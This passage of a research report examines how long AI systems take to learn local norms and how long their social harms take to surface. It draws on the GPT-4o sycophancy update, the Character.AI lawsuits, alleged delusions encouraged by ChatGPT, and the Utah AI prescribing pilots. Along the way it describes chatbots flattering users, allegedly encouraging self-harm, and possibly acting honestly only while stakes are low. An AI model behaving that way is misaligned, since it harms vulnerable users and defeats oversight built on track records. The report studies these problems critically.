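- A red cross appears right after the offending move, while "No response." could refer to anything in a 200-word message.
- One type of helper had instructions to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier discussions, which practically invites copying.

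The last point can't be the only cause, because other helpers were told to find the rule that the group enforced and still included the quirks. My best guess is that the stronger model matters most, but no experiment has separated these causes. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates would be an easy way to start.

### How little three-year-olds need

Children seem to pick up norms from very little evidence. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) describes an experiment in which 64 three-year-olds watched an adult do odd things with unfamiliar objects. In one task, he used a suction cup to push a block across a board and into a gutter. He never said this was the right way. A puppet called Max then got the block into the gutter by tilting the board.

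Half of the children had seen the adult act as if he knew the objects well, and they protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks. The other half had seen him do the same things as if he were making them up, and they protested in an average of 1.13 tasks. It made no difference whether he had looked at the child and used the child's name or had sat at another table and ignored the child. Unlike the models in NormGym, the children learned from the adult's behaviour without seeing anyone get into trouble.

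Expectations about norms start even earlier. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found signs of surprise when a group disapproved of someone who had behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who hadn't. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reports that older children changed how they treated others after brief exposure to a new group's norms.

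The three-year-olds had no hidden rule to find, so their results don't show that a toddler would beat Claude Opus 5 at NormGym. The adult's way of moving the block was arbitrary and nobody enforced it, so in a sense the protesting children had made up a norm, much as Claude Opus 5 made up no-go areas. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that young children may be "promiscuous normativists", who assume by default that what adults do is what one ought to do. This makes them fast learners, but it also leads them to see some norms that don't exist.

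Some psychologists doubt that children's early protests show much understanding of norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that familiar behaviour feels good and unfamiliar behaviour feels bad, so a lot of enforcement may be little more than irritation at something unexpected. That may well explain some of the protests against Max, but it doesn't easily explain why the adult's manner mattered so much, since both groups of children had seen the same actions.

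Children have one clear advantage over the helpers in the debates. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions once copying had a downside.

Neither test of language models covers the last step in Hadfield's sequence, learning when and how to sanction others. The newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait. People seem to learn how to sanction by observation too, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

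### Evidence that comes late, or not at all

In NormGym, a newcomer can watch up to nine other agents for 200 steps, or as many as 1,800 turns in total, and a cross marks every breach. Slow feedback therefore can't explain the models' failures. Developers could use simulations to work on how models use such evidence, without waiting for real-world feedback. The gap between the smallest models and Claude Opus 5 suggests that general progress already helps.

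Real groups are very different from NormGym, which Li and colleagues list among its limitations, along with its unchanging norms. In real life, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, much enforcement happens through criticism, exclusion or people's own consciences. For example, a resident who dislikes what a care robot did may tell her daughter about it on Sunday, and the robot may never find out why the family wants it removed.

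A rough calculation shows how much this could slow learning. Suppose a robot is testing whether a particular action is a breach. In NormGym, doing it once is enough. Now suppose that 40% of breaches draw a reaction the robot can detect, which is about how often people in Rai and colleagues' study expected strangers to react at all. The robot then has to do the action six times before the chance of having missed a breach falls below 5%. If it can detect only direct confrontation, at 8%, it has to do the action 36 times.

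Delayed feedback also makes it harder to tell which action caused a complaint. Suppose the robot does 200 different things during a shift, and at the end someone complains that it was rude. If exactly one action caused the complaint, the robot could leave out half of them on the next shift, see whether the complaint recurred, and keep halving the possible causes. Finding the cause would take up to eight shifts, even if the residents complained reliably. Running more robots wouldn't shorten the search if each home has its own rules.

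These waits have to happen one after another, but eight shifts is not a long time. The wait is much longer for norms that rarely apply, such as what to do in the common room on the day a resident dies. If a resident dies every two months, it takes a year to see six such days.

A robot doesn't have to learn every norm this way, because it can also ask. NormGym doesn't allow questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7% success rate when it knew the rule suggests how much an answer could help. Even if nobody can state the norm, the robot could describe what it is about to do and ask whether anyone would mind. It would still have trouble learning from residents who are too polite to say that they mind.

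## How long do the social harms of AI systems take to show?

OpenAI corrected a harmful ChatGPT update within days. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, took more than three years to stop minors from chatting freely with them. In both cases, people took longer to notice the harm or act on it than the harm took to occur.

Suppose the lonely man who talks to a chatbot in the evenings starts avoiding his friends after six months. His sister notices three months later. Researchers need two more years to show that chatbots cause this kind of withdrawal, and the developer changes its product a year after that. The total delay is three years and nine months, but only the first six months are a serial wait.

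Proving a harm can add further delay if nobody starts measuring early. A trial of six months' use that begins at release ends at about the time the man starts to withdraw, but one that begins after his sister complains adds six months to the other delays.

### Three cases

Most of the dates below come from companies and courts, in particular OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026).

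| Case | Release | First credible report | Developer's acknowledgement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | User feedback, by 27 April 2025 | Week of 28 April 2025 | New instructions on 27 April; old version back by about 29 April |
| Harm to minors on Character.AI (alleged) | 16 September 2022 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 23 October 2024, with condolences and new safety features | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025 |
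| Delusions encouraged by ChatGPT (alleged) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | By September 2025; seven lawsuits on 6 November 2025 | General risk acknowledged on 2 May 2025; blame for one death denied | Partial: parental controls, break reminders and, in August 2026, a version for teenagers |

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a combination of scores, called reward signals. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

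OpenAI's automated tests before launch mostly looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and hadn't explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of these testers still reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over these doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

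The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The flattery appeared in the first replies, so there was almost no serial wait. It took about two days to notice, and OpenAI could have avoided even that delay by listening to its testers. The problem was noticed quickly partly because ChatGPT had so many users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, put the number at 500 million a week.

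In that account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret bad advice, but less when they never find out it was bad or when they enjoy something that is slowly isolating them. OpenAI did not report whether anyone suffered lasting harm from what the model told them that weekend.

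The update was also easy to notice because it was sudden, so users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Thursday's. Seven lawsuits reported by Fortune (2025) allege that GPT-4o was already dangerously sycophantic when OpenAI first released it, almost a year before the update. If that is true, OpenAI corrected a sudden increase in flattery within days but left a steady level of it uncorrected for months. The evening chatbot's effects would probably be steady too, and the man would have no earlier version to compare it with.

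### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The court order describes her allegations, which a judge must treat as true when deciding whether a case can go ahead. The case ended in a settlement in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so the claim that the chatbot caused his death was never tested at trial.

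About 38 months passed between Character.AI's launch on the web and its limit on chats with minors:

- seven months from the launch to Setzer's first use;
- ten and a half months from his first use to his death;
- eight months from his death to the lawsuit;
- thirteen months from the lawsuit to the limit.

The warning signs allegedly appeared long before his death. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school basketball team. His parents saw this and later took him to a therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

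If the allegations are right, the first visible harm took about two months to appear. After that, the evidence was scattered. The boy's parents saw the withdrawal, the therapist made a diagnosis, and the company's system handled messages in which he called his life meaningless. The therapist might have connected these by asking about chatbots. Even so, one boy's decline would not have shown how often other users were harmed in similar ways.

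Character.AI responded to the lawsuit quickly but in a limited way. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company expressed condolences and announced new safety features, including a response to certain keywords related to suicide. Two Texas families also sued in December 2024. Their suit alleges that a chatbot encouraged a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025).

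Character.AI restricted minors without proof that its chatbots caused harm. In a statement that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, the company mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It could have acted on the same uncertainty a year earlier, or at launch. One likely reason for the delay is that about a tenth of its 20 million users were minors, which made restricting them expensive.

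The correction may also be incomplete. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children can still reach the open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the limit but asked what suddenly losing a chatbot would do to young people who had come to depend on it. Any harm from the correction would also take time to show.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The bankruptcy is only weak evidence that lawsuits eventually remove harmful products from the market. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them.

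### Proving that a chatbot caused a delusion

The allegations about delusions are harder to assess. The seven lawsuits of November 2025 claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. The next month, state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers, and the Iowa Attorney General published the letter. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October.

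The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, in an earlier private case, denied that its products were responsible for the death of a 16-year-old.

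It is hard to prove that chatbots cause delusions because some people become delusional without them. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, whatever software they use. Among 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, that would be 300,000 people a year, or more than 800 a day. Many of them would talk to ChatGPT while they were ill, and their families would find alarming conversations on their phones. If chatbots increased the risk by a tenth, they would cause 30,000 more cases a year, but nobody could identify those cases from the conversations alone.

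A randomised trial could detect such an increase, but to have an 80% chance of doing so within a year, it would need about 6.6 million people in each of two groups. No university could run a trial that large, but the two groups together would be only about 1% of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could in principle give each group a different version of the model and compare how many people in each later needed psychiatric care. It would need the users' consent, access to their medical records, and an ethical reason to give anyone the riskier version.

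For delusions, the time needed to prove cause is probably the largest part of the delay, and scale can shorten it. Developers can gather some useful evidence immediately, for example by testing how often a model agrees with a user who says his neighbours are sending him coded messages. They can then reduce that behaviour before anyone knows how many psychotic episodes it causes, much as a doctor would avoid encouraging the same belief.

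Courts may not settle the scientific question either. The states are suing under consumer protection law, so a court can decide a case based on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. In an earlier wave of such cases, over social media, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta, which owns Instagram. That was in 2023, about 13 years after Instagram launched. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

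### Harms that few people were looking for

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the popularity of AI companions and some harms of sycophancy surprised most observers. They argue that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress because they come from complicated interactions between technology and people. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose 2021 predictions about AI technology proved very accurate, but whose predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialised when they wrote.

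One forecaster's record isn't much evidence, and the problem wasn't a complete surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that people had long discussed addiction and other mental health problems with chatbots, mostly by analogy with social media. According to Garcia's complaint, Google employees had also worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and in 2021 Google declined to release the system that Character.AI's founders had built there. But a developer who has only a general worry about mental health won't know to test whether a model will endorse a user's belief that he has discovered a new physics.

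Unexpected harms take longer to notice, because researchers rarely measure what they don't expect. They can also involve a serial wait, since people need time to invent new uses. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Tests in 2022 couldn't have observed this habit because hardly anyone had it yet, and testers who imagined it would have had to guess how common it would become.

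### What a month-long trial can show

Experiments can find harms before families and lawyers do. So far, the main trials of chatbot use have lasted for weeks.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They found that relationship-seeking AI was appealing at first but became less enjoyable over four weeks, even as people grew more attached to it and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

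The table below compares this work with the studies of loneliness from the start of the report.

| Study | People | Length | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Kinds of chatbot voice and conversation, assigned at random | No significant effect on loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | About 3,500 | Up to 4 weeks | More and less relationship-seeking AI, assigned at random | Less enjoyment, more attachment |
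| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Daily personal chats or none required, assigned at random | More loneliness with daily chats |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | Two weeks without AI or one day, assigned at random | Less loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More than 2,000 | 1 year | People's own levels of social chatbot use | More use predicted more emotional isolation |

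The result from Kirk and colleagues matters especially to developers who rely on ratings. People can enjoy a product less and still want it more, so neither a good first rating nor frequent use shows that the product is good for them. Enjoyment and wanting diverged within a month. That is much better than having to wait five years, but it doesn't show whether the attachment would later fade or start to crowd out other relationships.

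A month can be too short to detect even harms that appear fairly soon. If researchers had enrolled Setzer in a four-week trial on the day he started using Character.AI, the trial would have ended in mid-May 2023, probably before the changes his mother described. In practice, they would probably have excluded him because he was a minor.

The amount of use also matters. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, or roughly two and a half hours over the month. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening passes that total on the third evening. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

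Trials can also miss harms that are rare. The four-week trial of 981 people covered about 75 user-years. If a harm affects one user in a thousand each year, that trial had only about a 7% chance of including a case. The French trial covered about 950 user-years, counting its control group, but at that rate the expected number of cases would still be less than one. Longer trials would help, and so would larger ones if the harm can occur within a month.

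Trials that randomly assign individuals also miss changes in the people around them. If one man gets a chatbot to talk to in the evenings, his friends may still call and invite him to dinner, but they might stop if they all had chatbots too. Researchers could give chatbots to whole towns or student residences and compare them with others, but they would have to wait for habits there to change.

The year-long study by Folk and Dunn covers more time but gives weaker evidence of causation, because participants chose how much to use chatbots. A randomised trial of that length would be valuable but hard to run, because its control group would have to spend a year avoiding products that more than a billion people use.

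### Learning in school

Researchers who study AI in education have had to wait less time for results than those who study loneliness. Students take tests every few weeks, and schools already keep the results. A researcher can let some classes use a chatbot and compare their scores with those of other classes at the end of term.

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports on a Stanford review that found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

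Some of the other 1,634 papers may have had different aims, such as describing how teachers use AI, so the 3% isn't a failure rate. But students had been able to use ChatGPT for almost four years when the review appeared, long enough for several rounds of term-long experiments. For effects on learning within a single term, the shortage of good studies is therefore a bigger problem than the time the effects take to appear. More researchers and more schools willing to take part could fix that shortage fairly quickly.

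Some effects take a whole childhood to show. A child who started school at six in the autumn of 2023 will turn 18 around 2035, and until then no one can see how well people write at 18 if they have had a chatbot since their first year at school. Schools can't wait that long to make rules, and New York City and Los Angeles have already announced bans on student use.

### How long drug harms take to show

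The three chatbot cases all came to light because someone noticed and complained, so they may make the usual delay look shorter than it is. Slow harms that nobody has noticed yet can't appear in a table. Medicine offers a fairer sample, because researchers can follow every drug that a regulator approves.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs until early 2017 and counted withdrawals, new warnings of the most serious kind, and safety announcements by the regulator. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half took between 2.5 and 6 years.

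Character.AI introduced an age limit 38 months after launch, which would fall within that middle half. ChatGPT will have been available for 4.2 years in February 2027. If its harms emerged on the same schedule as those of drugs, a large share of them would still be undiscovered.

The comparison is a useful warning about short trials. Most of the main trials behind drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. They are about as large as the study by Fang and colleagues, and often longer. Drug companies run these trials specifically to satisfy a regulator, but about a third of the drugs needed a serious correction later.

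The 4.2-year figure is less useful as an estimate of the serial wait, because it includes the time it took for doctors to start prescribing a drug, for patients to be harmed, for someone to report the harm, and for the regulator to investigate and act. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 within an hour of taking a drug could take years to find if few people take it, whereas a popular chatbot could reach 50,000 people in a day.

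Other differences make the harms of drugs easier to detect. Doctors know what they prescribed, and they can report suspected side effects to the regulator. Setzer's therapist had no prescription record from which to learn about his use of Character.AI. Chatbot companies do have one advantage over drug companies, since they can keep a full record of every conversation.

Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change while researchers study it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, it would make 21 in 4.2 years, and a regulator who proved that the original version had harmed people would still have to find out whether the latest one did.

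## Can trust in an AI system be established faster than its track record?

People often trust an AI system within minutes, long before anyone has evidence that it deserves trust. Good evidence can also come quickly if the failures are fairly common, show up soon and happen independently. Rare or slow failures take much longer to rule out. The system's *track record*, meaning its observed behaviour in real use, loses some of its value each time the developer replaces the model.

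Suppose the lonely man asks his evening chatbot whether he should lend his savings to a cousin. The chatbot is trustworthy if it would advise him competently and honestly, with his interests in mind. But he may trust it because it is friendly, whether or not it is trustworthy. Evidence connects his trust to the chatbot's trustworthiness when it helps him tell a chatbot that deserves his trust from one that doesn't. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a common division of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) separates people's judgments of these qualities from the decision to depend on someone.

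A capable chatbot could work out much of the right advice about the loan, and also how to win the man's trust, which it could do without being honest. But it can't give him evidence that it is trustworthy just by calculating, because a dishonest chatbot could show him the same reasoning and make the same promises. He needs evidence that a bad chatbot would struggle to fake, and a long record of good advice is the most familiar example.

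### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails each case independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set that chance to 5% and take logarithms, we get *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After *n* independent cases without a failure, a system's failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving that record.

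Utah is now collecting a record of this kind. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, up to 500 patients. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

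If the AI makes no mistakes with the first 100 patients, its error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers about 500 further patients. That would bring the total to about 600, and the limit to about 0.5% if the AI still made no mistakes.

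The pilot doesn't require a perfect record, however. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement requirement, although the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%.

The first 100 patients also provide little evidence of how often the AI would seriously harm someone by itself, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription. If 400 more patients complete the second stage unharmed, the upper limit on that rate is 0.75%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of treating those 400 without seriously harming any of them.

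*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm in a trial's results to ask how many patients took part and for how long. Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so the AI could reach the third stage before anyone had used its prescriptions for more than about 12 weeks. Twelve weeks may be enough for acne creams, which the company chose partly because they are low-risk.

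A clean record would be less reassuring for chronic illness. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A clean record for all 1,250 would put the error rate below 0.24%. But the Utah Medical Board (2026) warned that people who keep refilling prescriptions without a new assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Reviewers could miss this problem even if they checked every renewal on the day it was made.

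### Replacing years with miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that it was no worse than those drivers.

Kalra and Paddock also considered two harder goals and estimated how long a fleet of 100 cars would take to meet them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

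| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Their failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

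Most of these waits can be shortened by gathering evidence in parallel. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about 46 days and 11 billion miles in about five years, and a mile in one car provides roughly as much evidence about sudden crashes as a mile in another.

But someone has to put 10,000 unproven cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving couldn't prove safety before release, and recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Utah's stages are a small version of that idea. As the cars get better, their failures become rarer and any improvement takes longer to measure. Showing that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving.

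Chatbots can gather cases much faster than cars. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has at least one conversation a week, together they have more than 275 million conversations in less than two days. But bad advice is harder to detect than a fatal crash, because people may not learn that the advice was bad until much later, if ever.

### Failures that extra cases don't rule out

Some failures hit every copy of a system at once, as when a bad update made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025. Suppose a million copies of a chatbot run for three years without such a failure. If the failure could strike once a year, this record counts as three independent trials rather than three million, because all the copies would have failed together. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% a year on the chance of such a failure.

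Other failures appear only after long acquaintance. The lonely man may ask a chatbot about films for a year before he asks about his savings. If the chatbot behaved well only while little was at stake, its record for that year would look the same as an honest one's. Data from a million people's first months with it wouldn't help much to tell the two apart, since none of those people had yet trusted it with anything important.

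A clean record can also hide a failure that happens only in rare conditions. Suppose the acne AI always makes a dangerous mistake with patients who take a certain other medicine, and one patient in 1,000 takes it. There is a 61% chance that none of 500 patients takes it. The rule would correctly put the overall error rate below 0.6%, but the AI would still make the mistake with every patient who takes that medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends applying the rule to subgroups as well. If 50 of the 500 patients have very dark skin, for example, a clean record among them only puts the error rate for that group below about 6%.

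Conditions can also change after the tests. The pilot accepts only adults, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to offer the service from age 13. A record with adults wouldn't establish how well the AI treats teenagers.

### How people gain and lose trust in machines

People don't calculate 3/*n* before they trust something. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust usually grows slowly but can be "destroyed in an instant" by a single mistake. He and his colleagues had given people 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust. Eiser and White later reanalysed the ratings, which ran from −7 to +7, and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

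Later tests suggest that this depends on what people already think. When Eiser and White described similar events in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably, good news had the larger effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions mostly interpreted news to fit their views, but bad news still had more effect on the undecided. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also found that the type of news and people's earlier trust mattered.

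People may trust language models from the start. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. One experiment involved 420 students, some of whom saw only brief hints instead of having conversations. The model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had been, on average, about 95% sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that correct answer.

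| | After four conversations with a correct adviser | After four with a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

The students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they found out it had been wrong. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Across the four experiments, reliance on the model tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. In the first experiment, for example, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded people in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

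Four correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%, so it is also worrying that 67% of those students then abandoned a correct answer because of the model's output. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a record of helpful advice benefited the AI advisers more.

These were short conversations about questions with definite answers, and the model had instructions to be persuasive. The lonely man might be more careful with his savings, but he would also get worse feedback, because nobody would tell him the right answer after each evening's conversation.

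People don't always lose trust in an AI system after it makes an error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust was unchanged after experiencing hallucinations, which are false statements that language models make up. Another 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. People may find betrayal harder to forgive. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people tended to label a language model a "bad actor" after it betrayed them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating the other.

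*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) similarly found that trust in a robot rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. Even two errors made people less willing to give the robot another task. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated their trust in a robot before and after it broke that trust. By the end, trust had recovered to an average of 7.89 among those who received an explanation, nearly its earlier level, but only to 6.21 among the others. An explanation can therefore restore trust without a new record of good behaviour. This is useful if the explanation is true, but a persuasive system could also give a false one.

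### How much a new model inherits

GPT-4.5 was already out of service when Jones and colleagues published their study of it in November 2026. Even a model that stays in service can change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks in its first year. At that pace, a new version of an AI prescriber would be ready before the old one had finished Utah's first two stages, which take at least 12 weeks. Releasing new models less often would give each a longer record but delay improvements.

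Some of an old model's track record should still count toward its replacement. Suppose the old model handled 10,000 cases and the new one has handled 100, both without a failure. If none of the old record carries over, the new model's failure rate is below 3%. If each old case counts as a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 1,100 new cases and the limit falls to about 0.27%. If the old record carries over completely, the limit is 0.03%. The right weight is hard to choose because a small change in training can alter one kind of behaviour a lot and leave others almost untouched.

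A developer could compare the two models directly by giving them the same 10,000 stored acne cases. If the models recommend the same treatment in 9,800 cases, physicians can concentrate on the other 200, and the old evidence about how patients fared with the treatments both models recommended remains useful. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, so a test of this size is realistic.

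This works much less well for the evening chatbot. A different reply on the first evening could change what the man says next, and the old transcripts don't show how he would have answered. After a few months, the two models could have led him into quite different habits. So evidence about long relationships, which is the slowest to collect, is probably also the hardest to carry over from one model to the other.

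People trust newcomers in other fields. A patient may trust a doctor who is new to the job because medical schools have already trained many good doctors. Eiser and White call this role-based trust. An AI developer could earn similar trust by releasing many models without serious problems, and frequent releases would build that record faster. But each release adds only one case to the record. Even if the developer's methods stayed the same, ten good releases in a row would still leave up to a 26% chance that the next has a serious problem.

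### Trust without long acquaintance

Waiting for a track record may be unnecessary if there are other good reasons to trust a system. Inspecting the model's internals might provide one. Researchers can already find and adjust some internal patterns that affect behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. An inspector might find a tendency to flatter before any lonely person uses the chatbot.

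However, inspection methods also need a track record before people can trust them. Suppose researchers secretly give 30 models a tendency to deceive, and an inspector finds it in all 30. The inspector's miss rate is then below about 10%, but only for the kinds of deception that the researchers thought to plant. Nobody can yet inspect a leading model and rule out dishonesty in new situations. Inspection is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't yet replace testing.

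Formal guarantees are stronger where they apply. Nolla's AI is allowed to prescribe only topical treatments, which people put on their skin, and its medical team handles anything else. An ordinary program could check every prescription against the approved list and block any that aren't on it. Engineers could prove that this program works before the first patient signs up, without any track record. But a proof only covers what someone has defined precisely. A developer could prove that a chatbot never sends more than 50 messages an evening, but not that it is good for the man, because nobody has formally defined what is good for him.

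Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, and gives the people it harms a claim to compensation, even if nobody knows the failure rate. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that making biotechnology companies liable for damage was one of the particularly important conditions for maintaining trust. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Drug Topics (2026) reported that Doctronic has accepted liability for problems its system causes.

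How well this will work is uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company behind a prescribing AI is as responsible as a doctor would be. The patient also has to notice the harm and prove its cause, and the company has to be able to pay.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but insurers also need evidence about failure rates. Suppose each serious error by the acne AI costs $100,000. After 500 cases without such an error, the expected cost could still be anywhere from nothing to $600 per patient, about ten times what a patient pays Nolla in a year at $4.99 a month. Lowering the upper limit to $60 would take 5,000 cases without a serious error. Liability can cover the first patients before that evidence exists, but only if someone is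 willing to accept the uncertainty.

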